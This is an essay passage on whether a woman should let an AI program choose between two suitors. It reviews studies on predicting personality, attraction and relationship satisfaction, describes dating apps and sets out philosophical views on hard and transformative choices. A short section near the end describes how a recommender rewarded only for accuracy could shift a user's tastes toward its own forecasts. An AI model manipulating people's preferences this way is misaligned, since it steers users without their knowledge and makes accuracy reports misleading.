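Sartre might have said that she had already made a choice by asking the program. In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he describes a student who couldn't decide whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French forces. Sartre says that choosing an adviser already commits a person, because people who consult a particular priest know roughly what he will say. But a woman who asks a program to choose doesn't know whether it will name John or Paul. Her decision to ask can't be a hidden choice of John, so if the marriage becomes her own, it must be because of what she does later.

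Her saying that the marriage is her own isn't enough to show that it is. People in the photograph experiment sincerely explained why they preferred faces they had rejected, and people often value an option more after choosing it. She may be adjusting in the same way, or making the best of a marriage she can't leave. Her claim is more convincing if she could leave without losing her home or her children, and knows it. It is also more convincing if she can describe John's faults accurately and still wants to stay. If she says that they have always been honest with each other, when his messages show years of lies, the marriage she is claiming as her own is different from the one she has.

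If a woman can make a choice her own afterwards, she loses less by deferring to the program than it seemed, because she might regain some of the value of choosing during the marriage. She probably wouldn't regain all of it, because John would still know that the program had picked him. She would also need to make other decisions herself. If she let the program decide when to forgive John, where they should live and whether to have children, little of the marriage would be left for her to make her own.

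## How well a good partner can be predicted

The examples so far gave the algorithm a q of 0.65, or sometimes a perfect score, and neither figure came from a real program. Researchers have measured how well computers judge personality, first attraction and the happiness of existing couples, but they know much less about marriage.

### What the Facebook study measured

The claim that machines already know people better than their friends and families do comes largely from one study. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes. A program learned which Likes went with which traits. People who liked Salvador Dalí, for instance, tended to score high on openness. The program's estimates correlated at 0.56 with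 the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the program needed 10 Likes to judge someone better than a colleague could, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so a typical user's spouse would still have judged them better than the program did.

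A correlation can be turned into something like q. If the predictions and the true scores both follow a bell curve, a predictor with correlation r puts two people in the right order with a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At a correlation of 0.56, the program would correctly identify which of two volunteers scored higher on a trait about 69% of the time, compared with about 66% for a friend. A correlation of 0 would be no better than a coin toss, and a correlation of 1 would be right every time. Some of the program's small lead may be due to the friends' questionnaire, which had only ten items.

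Those comparisons used the volunteers' own answers as the standard. But Youyou and colleagues also used personality scores to predict things like substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and the program's scores predicted some of these better than the volunteers' own scores did. This finding is the study's best support for Harari. The scores still describe one person's character, whereas a good marriage depends on how two people get on. The researchers suggested that people might use such analysis when choosing romantic partners, but didn't test this.

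### Simulating a particular person

Researchers are now trying a more ambitious method, which is to build a "digital twin" of a person. They give a language model a long interview or survey from that person, then have it answer new questions as the person would.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes tests of twins built from interviews. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked each person the same questions two weeks apart and divided the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the twins scored 0.83 from the interview alone and 0.86 with survey answers added. They scored 0.80 on personality and 0.66 on economic games, where people make decisions about money. Another project, Twin-2K-500, surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds and reached 0.88 on a similar measure.

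A score above 1 would mean that the twin predicted people's answers better than their own earlier answers did. This is the closest these tests come to showing that the twin knows people better than they know themselves, and no score was above 1.

Twins that had only demographic facts about a person still scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey. Most of the accuracy therefore came from what people with similar backgrounds have in common, and the interview added about 0.09. A matchmaker needs that extra part, because John and Paul may be the same age and have the same education. The twins also did worst on the games, which is discouraging because choosing a partner is more like making a decision than giving an opinion.

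*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also found that twins' answers to a survey about trust in health care clustered around the middle of the scale, while real people's answers were more spread out. On two of the questions, the twins were far less distrustful than the people. If a woman can't bear being interrupted, a twin whose answers show only mild dislike of it would poorly predict whether she could live with Paul.

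### The parts of a first attraction

Even a perfect copy of a woman's survey answers might not show how she would feel about John when she met him. To study that, psychologists split one person's rating of another into parts:

rating = average + how generous the rater is + how liked the other person is + what is specific to the pair.

Suppose Anna and Beth each spend an evening with John and Paul and rate them from 1 to 9.

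| | John | Paul | Woman's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Beth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Man's average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The average rating is 5. On average, Anna gives ratings one point higher than that, and Beth one point lower. John receives ratings one point above the average, and Paul one point below. We would therefore expect Anna to give John 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. She gives him 8, so the part specific to Anna and John is +1. The same calculation gives −1 for Anna and Paul, −1 for Beth and John, and +1 for Beth and Paul.

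Beth is hard to please and Paul is not much liked, so we would expect her to give him only 3. This explains the last figure, which may look odd because she rates the two men equally.

When Anna chooses between the two men, her generosity makes no difference because it raises both ratings equally. How liked each man is matters, but a program that used only this would recommend John to both women. The program would have to predict the part that is specific to each pair to show that Beth likes Paul just as much. Matchmaking companies mostly claim to predict this part, since they promise each customer a match chosen for them.

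### What a computer could predict about speed dates

*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested which of these parts a computer could predict before two people met. Two groups of single students, one of 163 and one of 187, filled in a half-hour questionnaire covering more than a hundred traits and preferences. A week or two later, each student had four-minute speed dates with about twelve people and rated their desire for each one.

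The pair-specific part was the largest, accounting for about a third of the variation in desire. The other person's popularity accounted for about a quarter, and the rater's generosity for about an eighth. The rest was measurement error.

The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees. It can detect combinations of traits that the researchers didn't specify in advance. For example, it could detect whether extraverted men appeal mainly to women who say they want an extravert.

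The method predicted 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in how much people desired others in general, and 7 to 27 per cent of the variation in how much others desired them. It failed to predict desire specific to a particular pair, with results from −4.6 to 1.3 per cent. A negative result means guessing the average for every pair would have been more accurate.

The researchers also trained the program on the first group and tested it on the second. Its predictions of how much people would be liked correlated at 0.26 with the real figures. For the part of desire specific to each pair, the correlation was −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

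These results allow a rough estimate of q for a first meeting. Suppose a program predicts how well liked men are with a correlation of 0.26 and knows nothing about the pair-specific part. In the second group, only about two fifths of these two parts combined came from how well liked someone was, so the correlation between the program's predictions and one woman's preferences falls to about 0.16. By the formula above, the program would name the man she would like better about 55% of the time, which is only as good as the 0.55 used for the woman herself in the earlier examples.

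The method itself seems to have been sound. When the researchers gave it the daters' impressions from just after each date, it predicted 16 to 29 per cent of the pair-specific part. The most useful impression was a feeling of chemistry, though that is close to desire itself. The method also found combinations of traits that the researchers had planted in artificial data.

Joel and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure. Psychologists may not have found the right questions to ask. The pair-specific part may be the sum of many small effects, which would take many thousands of people to detect. Dating companies could look for such effects more easily than psychologists can. Tinder, for example, has about 50 million monthly users, according to the Los Angeles Times. The attraction may instead depend on what happens when two people meet, in which case no data collected beforehand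 could predict it.

The students were also unusually alike. Nearly all were about twenty, so the program could not learn that most twenty-year-olds would rather date each other than someone of forty. In a more varied group, a program could probably predict some of the pair-specific part from age, religion and background. But people already know these things about themselves, so this might raise q without raising it above p.

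Later research also suggests that people learn most by meeting. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a study by Eastwick and others in which 208 single people reported on 1,065 potential partners over seven months. Their reports about a particular person predicted their romantic interest better than facts about themselves did. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* also split speed-daters' first impressions into parts. It found that the pair-specific part helped predict whom people were interested in later, so the part the computer couldn't foresee was more than a passing mood.

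### Predicting happiness once a couple exists

A woman choosing a husband cares about much more than the first four minutes with him. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 studies from 29 laboratories, which followed 11,196 couples for 14 months on average. The researchers again used random forests, this time to predict how satisfied people were with their relationships.

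| What the program used | Share of variation in current satisfaction it predicted |
|---|---|
| The person's own judgements of the relationship | 45% |
| The partner's judgements of the relationship | 15% |
| The person's own traits | 19% |
| The partner's traits | 5% |

The most reliable predictors of relationship satisfaction were how committed people thought their partner was, how much they appreciated their partner, how sexually satisfied they were, how happy they thought their partner was, and how much the couple fought. Among personal traits, the best predictors were satisfaction with life, negative feelings, depression and insecurity in close relationships. By the end of the studies, people's judgements of the relationship predicted up to 18 per cent of the variation in relationship satisfaction, and personal traits predicted up to 12 per cent.

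A program that chooses between John and Paul from their questionnaires is using the partner's traits, and the last row of the table shows that these predict little. Five per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which would put two partners in the right order about 57 times in a hundred. The woman's own traits predict more, but they would be the same whichever man she married. Adding the partner's traits to hers raised the share of the variation explained only from 19 to 21 per cent, although the method could have detected traits that go well together.

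However, all these people had already chosen each other. Most pairs who would have been badly mismatched never became couples, so the partner's traits might matter more if a program were choosing from everyone.

The 45 per cent at the top of the table is less impressive than it looks. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, found that a single general factor accounts for most of the variation in 34 common relationship measures. A woman who is happy with her partner will tend to say that he is committed, that the sex is good and that they rarely fight. A program that uses these answers to predict her satisfaction is partly using answers that already reflect it.

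The program could hardly predict whether people would become more or less satisfied. No set of measures accounted for more than 5 per cent of the variation in this change. Whether their satisfaction will change is probably the most important thing for a couple to know on their wedding day, since they are presumably happy already and want to find out whether it will last.

Some researchers report much better results for break-ups. *Machine learning meets partner matching* mentions a test called ENRICH that predicted them with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, though it works properly only for existing relationships. That accuracy means little unless we also know how many couples broke up. In *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, for example, Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023) followed 101 couples for two years, and 17 separated. A prediction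 that every couple would stay together would have been right for 83 per cent of them.

Hilpert and colleagues measured how much each partner's emotions varied during an interaction and how closely the two partners' emotions were linked. These measures helped predict separation when the interaction was positive, but not when it was negative. The study was exploratory and included only 17 break-ups, so others need to repeat it. It used the kind of data that Harari's Google would have, but that data came from watching two people together, so nobody can collect it before they meet.

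### Whether people like what they say they want

Many matchmakers start by asking customers what they want in a partner. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps, using 10,358 people in 43 countries. It compared each person's ideals on 35 traits with the traits of their partner or a potential partner.

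People thought more highly of partners who were closer to their ideals, but the effect was small, at 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no connection. Part of the effect arose because people want many of the same things. A kind, intelligent man will match most women's ideals, and most women will like him. After the researchers accounted for how well the partner matched what people generally want, the effect fell to 0.11. The effect of matching on a single trait, such as wanting a funny man and meeting one, averaged only 0.04.

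If we treat these figures as correlations, matching a woman's stated ideals would identify which of two men she will like better about 56 times in a hundred. Matching only the part of her ideals distinctive to her would do so 53 to 54 times. The effects were about as large for people who stated their ideals before the relationship began, so it seems people weren't simply describing the partner they already had.

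People were also wrong about some of their preferences. Attractiveness influenced both sexes more than they said it would, especially women. Women overestimated how much they cared about earning potential, and men underestimated it. An algorithm could correct for these errors, and this is one of the clearer cases where it might predict what someone responds to better than they can. But in Harari's example, Google would reduce the weight the person gives to looks, and Eastwick and colleagues' results don't establish whether looks should have less influence.

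### How the matchmakers of 2026 work

The new AI matchmakers mostly replace swiping with an interview or a survey. A model then compares the user's answers with other people's, and the app introduces the user to one person or a few.

*AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) describes Known, a dating app that calls its users and talks to them for about half an hour. It asks about past relationships, religion and the kind of person they like, and analyses their hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as their answers. If both people accept a match, the app books a restaurant, and they can message each other only from the morning of the date.

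Date Drop, which The Stanford Daily's *Love at Stanford* (2026) describes as a student-run platform, sends out weekly matches. It first asks about 50 questions on values and other aspects of compatibility, then asks for feedback after each match to improve the next one, according to KFI AM 640's *Stanford's Date Drop Matchmaking Algorithm Creates Campus Dating Frenzy* (2026). Fate, in London, shows people five matches after an interview and requires a written reason for each rejection, TVovermind reports. Hindustan Times' *Cheat code* describes several apps available in India or about to launch there, including Flutrr, which lets a customer's AI avatar chat with the avatars of potential partners.

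Of these methods, feedback after dates seems the most promising, because the speed-dating research suggests that people learn most about the pair-specific part by meeting. But if Anna reports on six men she has met, the program still has to predict how she would get on with a seventh. Flutrr's avatars could in principle simulate that meeting in advance, but the tests of digital twins don't show that this would work, since they compared survey answers and decisions in games. Someone would have to check whether two avatars get on well when the two real people do.

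The Hindustan Times also reports that the bots look for things people have in common, such as a love of hiking. This may make a first conversation easier, but Joel and colleagues cite earlier research in which similarity was almost unrelated to attraction when people met face to face. The newspaper adds that the AI isn't designed to notice whether someone is violent or secretly married. This is a serious gap, because a woman would have more reason to follow a warning about violence than any other advice.

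The apps' success figures are hard to interpret. TVovermind reports that Ditto, a matchmaker for students, has arranged more than 12,000 dates and that 92 per cent of matched pairs wanted a second one, but it gives no source. People who had a bad date may be less likely to answer a survey, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many pairs would have wanted a second date if Ditto had matched them at random.

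Date Drop's founder, Henry Weng, claims that its matches turn into dates at about ten times the rate of matches on apps like Tinder, according to Founded. This could be true even if Date Drop's algorithm were useless. Suppose a Tinder user goes out with one of their twenty matches, while a Date Drop user goes out with half of theirs. The second rate is ten times the first, but the main reason may be that the Date Drop user has only one match a week to think about.

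Known has not shared its user numbers, and individual customers report mixed results. One woman in San Diego talked to her second match for four hours and saw him again. Another user told the Los Angeles Times that her match wasn't her type. A woman in Bengaluru told the Hindustan Times that the app Wavelength had suggested more than 30 people without finding her a partner.

Academic researchers have reported a clearer gain, but in matches rather than dates or relationships. The Brighter Side of News' *New algorithm increases successful dating site matches by more than 25%* describes an algorithm that produced at least 27 per cent more matches on a dating site. Its designers noticed that users become pickier when they already have a lot of matches, and took this into account when deciding which profiles to show. So at least some of the gain came from predicting how picky a user would be that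 day, which doesn't help anyone choose between two potential partners.

### What a fair trial would measure

A fair trial would randomly assign people who signed up for the same service to one of four groups. The first group would meet someone the program chose for them. The second would meet a random person who satisfied their basic requirements, such as age and wanting children. The third would meet someone who is generally well liked, and the fourth would choose their own match from the profiles.

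If the program did no better than chance, customers would be paying only for an introduction. If it beat chance but not the well-liked group, it could identify popular people but not which pairs were well suited. Only the comparison with people who chose for themselves would show whether q is higher than p.

Users in the first three groups shouldn't know how they were matched, because believing that a program has found the right person might itself make a date go better. The dating site OkCupid once tested this possibility on its users. The researchers should also count everyone, including pairs who never met and people who stopped replying.

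The trial could measure the program's effect over the first year without being enormous. Suppose 10 per cent of random pairs were still together after twelve months, and the program raised this to 15 per cent. The researchers would need just under 700 pairs in each of those two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company that had really arranged 12,000 dates could manage that. Marriage is much harder to study because few first dates lead to it. If the program raised the share of pairs who married from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the researchers would need nearly 8,000 pairs in each group. They would then have to wait many more years to find out whether the marriages were happy.

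### A first date, a year and a marriage

For a first date, q seems to be only slightly above one half when a program has to rely on questionnaires. The woman's own p may be no higher before she has met the men. A program might well predict better than she does if it collected other women's reports on the men, which were the better guide in the experiment with five-minute dates. But once she has spent a few minutes with both men, she knows something about her own attraction that the questionnaires didn't contain. She still loses little by letting a program arrange the date, because a wrong guess wastes only an evening.

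The algorithm has its best chance at around a year, provided the relationship already exists. A program could then use people's own reports on their relationships without the excessive optimism that misled MacDonald and Ross's dating students. In the 43 couple studies, people's judgements of their relationships predicted up to 18 per cent of the variation in later satisfaction, which would be enough to identify the more satisfied of two couples about 64 times in a hundred. But that figure compares different couples, and a woman could use such a program to choose between John and Paul only if she had been in a relationship with each of them.

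For a marriage, nobody knows p or q. The longest of the couple studies lasted four years. Testing a matchmaker would require measuring people before they met and then following them as they became couples, and Joel and colleagues knew of no research that had done this when they wrote about speed dating. The failure to predict changes in satisfaction fits Daniel First's view that life decisions are too particular to learn from data, but it doesn't prove him right, because the researchers had only questionnaires. The speed dates took place in 2005 and 2007, long before a program could interview someone for half an hour.

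We can still calculate how accurate a program would have to be. If the woman's p is 0.55, L is 100 and she values making the choice herself at 15, she should defer only if q is above 0.70. To reach that level, the program's forecasts would have to correlate at about 0.59 with how well each marriage would turn out for her. The Facebook program reached 0.56, and it only had to predict people's answers to a questionnaire.

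## Whether a right answer exists before the choice

All these figures depend on the assumption that one of the two men would make the woman a better husband than the other, and that this is already true when she asks the program. If it isn't, the program has no right answer to find, and q, p and L have no meaning in her case.

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) sorts choices into easy, hard and transformative ones and examines how far AI can help a rational person with each. It assumes an AI that has no biases and draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist, so the limits it finds would also apply to Harari's Google.

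A choice is easy in Villiger's sense if the person could in principle rank the options, even if it took some thought. AI makes such choices quicker and more accurate. A weather app is a better guide than a glance at the sky for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, and a film service saves its customers hours by listing first the films they will probably like. Some choices between partners are also easy in this sense, even when they are painful. If the woman wants three children more than anything else and learns that Paul will never agree to any, she knows not to choose him.

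Villiger thinks a program has more trouble predicting preferences when the options are less alike, even if the choice is easy. It can learn from thousands of examples how someone chooses between two films, but it has few examples of people choosing between a film and cleaning the bathroom.

### Two men on a par

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that some choices have neither a best option nor a tie. She describes a hard choice as one where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. In her simplest example, a person chooses between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to them right now. They might try both and find that neither tastes better. To test whether the two taste equally good, Chang improves the pie by adding whipped cream. If the desserts had been equal, the improved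 pie would taste better than the sorbet. But the person may still find that neither tastes better, in which case the original desserts weren't equal.

The same test works for husbands. Suppose the woman thinks neither John nor Paul is better for her, and then John gets a slightly better job, which she would welcome. If the men had been equal, the job would make John the better choice. If she still thinks neither is better, they weren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

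The obvious reply is that one man really is better and the woman doesn't know which. Chang answers that people have authority over how a dessert tastes to them, so ignorance can't explain that case, and we shouldn't assume it explains the others. This is less convincing for marriage, because nobody has such authority over how the next forty years will go. Chang also argues that people need only be certain enough to act. Someone walking to work can be sure enough that the kitchen lights are off without going back to check. But she accepts that this is harder when the stakes are higher, and they are very high when choosing a life partner.

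Some philosophers think instead that words like "better" are too vague to give a definite answer in hard choices, and others think the options can't be compared at all. Raz used a version of the small-improvement test to argue for incomparability. A better-informed algorithm could solve the woman's problem only if ignorance is what makes her choice hard. On the other views, there might be no right answer for it to find, even with complete information about both men.

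So a verdict of "50 per cent John" could mean several things. If the program lacks information, she should wait for more. If the men are equally good, she can toss a coin. If they are on a par, more information won't settle the choice, and she has to make it herself.

The possibility of parity also weakens the case for deferring on average. Let h be the share of choices in which the two partners are on a par. Deferring can't get anyone the better partner in those cases, so it pays only when

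(1 − h) × (q − p) × L > v.

With the earlier gap of 0.10, an L of 100 and a v of 4, a woman gains 6 units by deferring if h is zero and breaks even if h is 0.6. Nobody knows what h is for marriage, but it may well be high among the final two or three candidates, since a sensible person has usually ruled out anyone clearly worse by then.

### Making a reason by committing

Chang thinks people can choose rationally between options on a par by committing to one of them. She gives the example of choosing between philosophy and law in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026). A person who commits to philosophy creates, by their own will, a reason to be a philosopher that they didn't have before. In the same way, the woman might look at John's patience and decide to build her life around it. Her commitment would then make John the right choice for her, which he wasn't before.

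People can create a reason by committing to something, suspicious as that may seem, but only when their other reasons don't settle the matter. Someone who commits to a cruel man doesn't make him a good choice, because the other reasons already rule him out. A sceptic could still say that a woman who commits to John has only made herself want him more. Even if that's true, the program couldn't have found the answer by examining her beforehand, unless it was forecasting her decision.

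Chang contrasts committing with drifting, which is choosing an option without putting oneself behind anything about it. If the woman marries John only because Google named him, she has drifted. Villiger says an AI can help a drifter in the way a coin toss can.

He thinks AI can do more for someone who wants to commit. Talking to a chatbot about the options may lead the person to a new reason, or the chatbot may write a sentence that the person recognises as a reason and adopts. For example, it might write that marrying Paul would mean a life in which the woman is often surprised, and she might realise that this is the kind of life she wants to stand for. If Paul's unpredictability was already part of what made the two men seem on a par, it isn't a new consideration, but her decision to care about it in particular is new.

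Villiger accepts that if someone choosing a partner simply adopts a chatbot's recommendation, the commitment isn't their own. On his view it also has no reason behind it, because language models produce text, not reasons. The person has to see for themselves that the text gives them a reason. In practice, they may find it hard to tell whether they have recognised a reason or are just impressed by fluent writing.

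### Why behaviour doesn't show parity

A program that learns from behaviour will have trouble detecting that a choice is hard. Villiger imagines someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If they commit to tennis, they will play it again next time, just like someone who always preferred it. If they drift into tennis, they may play football next time, just like someone who doesn't care which they play.

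Two women might both stop answering Paul's messages and marry John, one because she preferred John from the first evening, the other because she found the men on a par and committed herself to John. Their records are the same, and a program that uses them only to predict whom each woman wants now will be right about both. But if it uses them to advise a third woman who is still undecided, it will present as a finding that women like her are better off with men like John, when she was free to decide that herself. This adds to the problem of telling wants from errors, because the program misinterprets one woman's record even though neither woman made an error.

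Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that an AI agent built to pursue several goals by optimising cannot identify options that those goals fail to rank. A matchmaking program of this kind might give John 71 points and Paul 69, but the scores would not show that the order depended on how somebody had weighted kindness against excitement.

In the Cherwell interview, Chang says designers should build AI that recognises hard choices and hands them back to people. Villiger suggests that a program might spot them by looking for options that differ in kind, where neither is better on every important point and several explanations fit the person's behaviour equally well. These signs seem too common to be much use in dating, because almost any two men differ in kind and almost any record has several explanations. It might work better for the program to ask the woman, before giving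 a verdict, whether John's new job, or Paul paying off some of his debts, would decide her choice. If no small change would, the program should at least consider that the men are on a par.

### Choosing a life one hasn't lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). As Villiger explains her argument, people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Until someone has a child, they don't know what being a parent is like for them, so they can't say how much they would value it or compare it with staying childless. The experience may also change what they value. A person who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home.

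It isn't obvious that marriage is transformative in this way. A woman who has lived with John for five years already knows most of what being married to him is like, and the wedding may change little besides her taxes. A bride who has never lived with a man, and who met her husband only twice before the wedding, knows far less. Whether marriage is a new experience also depends on how narrowly we describe it. Many people have already shared a home with a man they love before they marry. Hardly anyone has already been John's wife, but if that makes marrying him transformative, then becoming his colleague is transformative too, and so is nearly everything else.

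The woman is also choosing between two marriages. If she has never been married, she doesn't know what marriage is like, but it would be new to her with either man. She can ignore what the two marriages would have in common and compare the differences, which she may know a good deal about, such as how each man behaves when he is tired. This comparison doesn't help her decide whether to marry at all.

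Changes in her values are harder to leave out, because John and Paul might change them in different ways. This can happen slowly, over twenty years of shared friends and arguments, without any single new experience. So choosing a life partner often seems to be transformative in L. A. Paul's second sense, even for a woman who has lived with both men. If the marriage will probably bring children, the choice is transformative in both senses.

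### Asking people who have been there

A natural reply is that the woman should ask people like her who have already made the choice. A program could find ten thousand women with her temperament and background who married men like John or Paul, and check how their marriages went.

Villiger's first objection is about units. It is easy to record whether two people divorced, so a program can learn to predict the probability of divorce. Recording how much a marriage was worth to someone is much harder. In decision theory, each person's utilities have their own zero and their own unit, as temperatures do in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If one wife's utility is u, the same value on another wife's scale is

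a × u + b,

and nobody knows a or b. Suppose a woman who married a man like John reports 80, and a woman who married a man like Paul reports 60. If the second woman's units are twice as large as the first's and their zeros coincide, her 60 is equivalent to 120, and her marriage was the better one.

We can convert between temperature scales because we know where the freezing and boiling points of water fall on each. Converting between the two women's utility scales would likewise require two experiences that we knew how to place on both. Villiger thinks there are no such experiences.

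A woman who has been married to both kinds of man can rank her two marriages regardless of the units she uses. But few women have been, and most of them left or lost their first husband. They also judge both marriages after the second has had time to change them as people.

Ordinary ratings are easier to collect. The program could ask wives to rate their marriages from 1 (extremely disliked) to 7 (extremely liked). Villiger points out that the steps between ratings may be unequal, that people may mean different things by "liked", and that liking something isn't all there is to its value.

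These objections seem decisive when average ratings are close and much weaker when they are far apart. If wives like her gave men like John an average of 5.9 and men like Paul an average of 5.6, a slight difference in how the two groups understood the question could explain the gap. If the averages were 5.9 and 1.8, it would be reckless to ignore them just because people use words differently. Ratings could therefore give the woman good reason to avoid a certain kind of marriage, though she would learn little from them about the part of an attraction that is specific to her and one man.

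The ratings have another defect that better measurement wouldn't fix. Women who have been married for twenty years rate their marriages by the tastes those marriages have given them. If life with a domineering man teaches many women to want very little, they may rate their marriages as high as 6. The program could then accurately tell a woman choosing a partner that women like her end up content with such men, and she might be horrified to learn it.

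### Whether her own emails would help

A program that had read all the woman's emails might seem to avoid these problems, because it would use her own values, not other people's. In medicine, Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a similar model could predict what unconscious patients would want by using their own emails, blogs and social media posts, along with data on similar patients. The bioethicist Schwan has suggested that such a model might even help to justify overruling conscious patients who decide against their deeper commitments. Schwan's suggestion is quite close to Harari's argument about Google.

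Villiger thinks such a predictor still relies on other people. Suppose it predicts that someone would value being a parent because they watch a lot of baby videos. This prediction also needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos tend to value parenthood more, which the program learned from others. Personal data only put the person in a smaller group. A generalisation can come from someone's own past, since a person who has always chosen vanilla ice cream will probably choose it again, but nobody has made past choices about something new to them. So the program can use other people's values about the experience in question, or the person's own values about something else.

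This argument shows less than Villiger wants it to. A doctor who warns someone about an allergy also relies on what happened to other people, and the warning can still be right about the patient's own body. Other people's experiences can likewise be good evidence of how the woman will feel about life with John. She may not learn from them why she would value that life, which matters if she wants to choose for her own reasons, but that wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

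Villiger's case is stronger when he supposes that the forecasts are accurate. The woman would then know how she was going to change, but she might still feel no connection with the person she would become. A program could build a digital copy of her, marry it to John and let her talk to it, but she would be talking to a simulation of someone who had been through the marriage. Villiger sees no reason why that should help her more than talking to a real wife who used to be much like her.

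She would also have to decide whose values should count. Richard Pettigrew's answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to give a person's past, present and future selves each some weight and choose what does best overall. Leave out her past selves for simplicity, and suppose the program can put the others on one scale:

| | Life with John | Life with Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her as she is now | 50 | 70 |
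| Value to the person that life would make her | 80 | 65 |

If she gives her present self half the weight, John scores 65 and Paul 67.5, so she should marry Paul. If she gives her present self only 30 per cent, John scores 71 and Paul 66.5, so she should marry John. The answer switches from John to Paul when the weight on her present self rises above about 43 per cent. The program has supplied all four numbers, but it can't supply the weight, because predicting what will happen doesn't settle how much she should care about her future values. Villiger calls this a normative question, and philosophers disagree about it. Pettigrew's method also needs a common scale for her different selves, so it has the same problem of units.

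Villiger concludes that AI can't make a transformative choice rational if it wasn't already. If he means that a program can't identify the one rational option, he seems to be right whenever the answer depends on the weights, but sometimes it doesn't. If a life with Paul would be worth 20 to her now and 10 to the person she would become, John is the better choice whatever weights she chooses. If a program could forecast this, she would need no other information to decide.

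### Telling people that they match

The discussion so far has left out the forecast's own effect on the marriage. A woman who hears that John is a 90 per cent match may smile at him more, forgive a dull first date and agree to a second. The forecast may then come true partly because she believed it.

OkCupid tested this by lying to users about their match percentage, which it calculated from each pair's answers to questions. Its co-founder Rudder reported in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014) that the company took pairs with a real score of 30 per cent and showed them 90 per cent, and later did the reverse with good matches. It told the users their correct scores afterwards. The results, from CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014), give the chance that a first message led to a conversation, which the company defined as an exchange of four messages.

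| | Site showed 30% | Site showed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Real score 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Real score 90% | 16% | 20% |

Badly matched pairs who were shown a false high score did about as well as well-matched pairs who thought they were badly matched. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", though pairs did best when they were well matched and believed it.

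Exchanging four messages is very different from being married. Wade (2014) makes a similar point in *Does Homogamy Matter*, noting that the gap between being a good match and believing it was small "in the space of four messages". Rudder's post also gives no sample size for the experiment, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between 16 and 17 per cent, or even 16 and 20, is chance. "Bad match" means only that OkCupid's formula gave the pair a low score, and if the formula was poor, many of these people may have suited each other well.

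Still, the figures show how a useless program could seem to work. Suppose a site had equal numbers of good and bad matches and decided by coin toss which pairs to label 90 per cent. Going by the table, 18.5 per cent of first messages between pairs with the high label would lead to conversations, against 13 per cent for the rest. The company could truthfully report that its high scores predicted success.

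In *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating* (2021), Liesel Sharabi, who studies communication at Arizona State University, surveyed online daters before and after a first date. Those who believed more strongly in compatibility matching reported better dates, and this belief mattered more than whether the algorithms actually worked.

For her doctoral dissertation, *Modality Switching in Online Dating*, Sharabi (2015) used a similar design, surveying 186 people who expected to meet someone from a dating site or app, and 94 of them again after the date. The more they believed that matching algorithms work, the more they wanted to see the person again. Yet people who had found their date by browsing wanted another date more than those whose site had done the matching. On average, people also found their dates less attractive after meeting them, so raising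 expectations risks disappointment.

Sharabi didn't assign people their beliefs about algorithms. Those who trust algorithms may simply be more hopeful, and hopeful people may enjoy their dates more whoever arranged them. OkCupid changed what people believed but measured only their messages. Together, the two studies make it plausible that belief helps a couple get started, but they provide no evidence about whether it still helps ten years later. In a 2026 talk, Sharabi called it a myth that the algorithms know the secret to compatibility (ASU News, *How dating app algorithms are changing the way people meet*, 2026).

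### Changing the person to fit the forecast

A program can also make its forecasts come true by changing what people want. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* (2023) argues that using AI to predict the treatment preferences of incapacitated patients raises a special moral problem. Villiger takes from Sharadin the point that a predictor can become more accurate either by learning people's preferences or by shifting them towards its predictions. Villiger's example is a film service whose customer only moderately enjoys a recommendation. The service could try another kind of film or keep recommending the same kind until the customer grows to like it. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure.

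A dating app could do the same without anyone intending it. Suppose the woman accepts 60 per cent of the men it recommends in January and 80 per cent in December. The app may have learned her taste, or she may have come to prefer accountants after a year of seeing mostly accountants. Either would produce the same rise, so an engineer who rewarded the program only for accuracy would reward it for changing her taste as well as for learning it.

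Hiding the forecasts from her, as in a fair trial of a matchmaker, would remove the effect of her believing them. The program would also have to make its forecasts before it had spent months choosing what she sees, because otherwise they might be accurate only because it had influenced her. Only the accuracy of forecasts made under both conditions measures the q that the argument for deferring depends on.

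### A match that works because people believed in it

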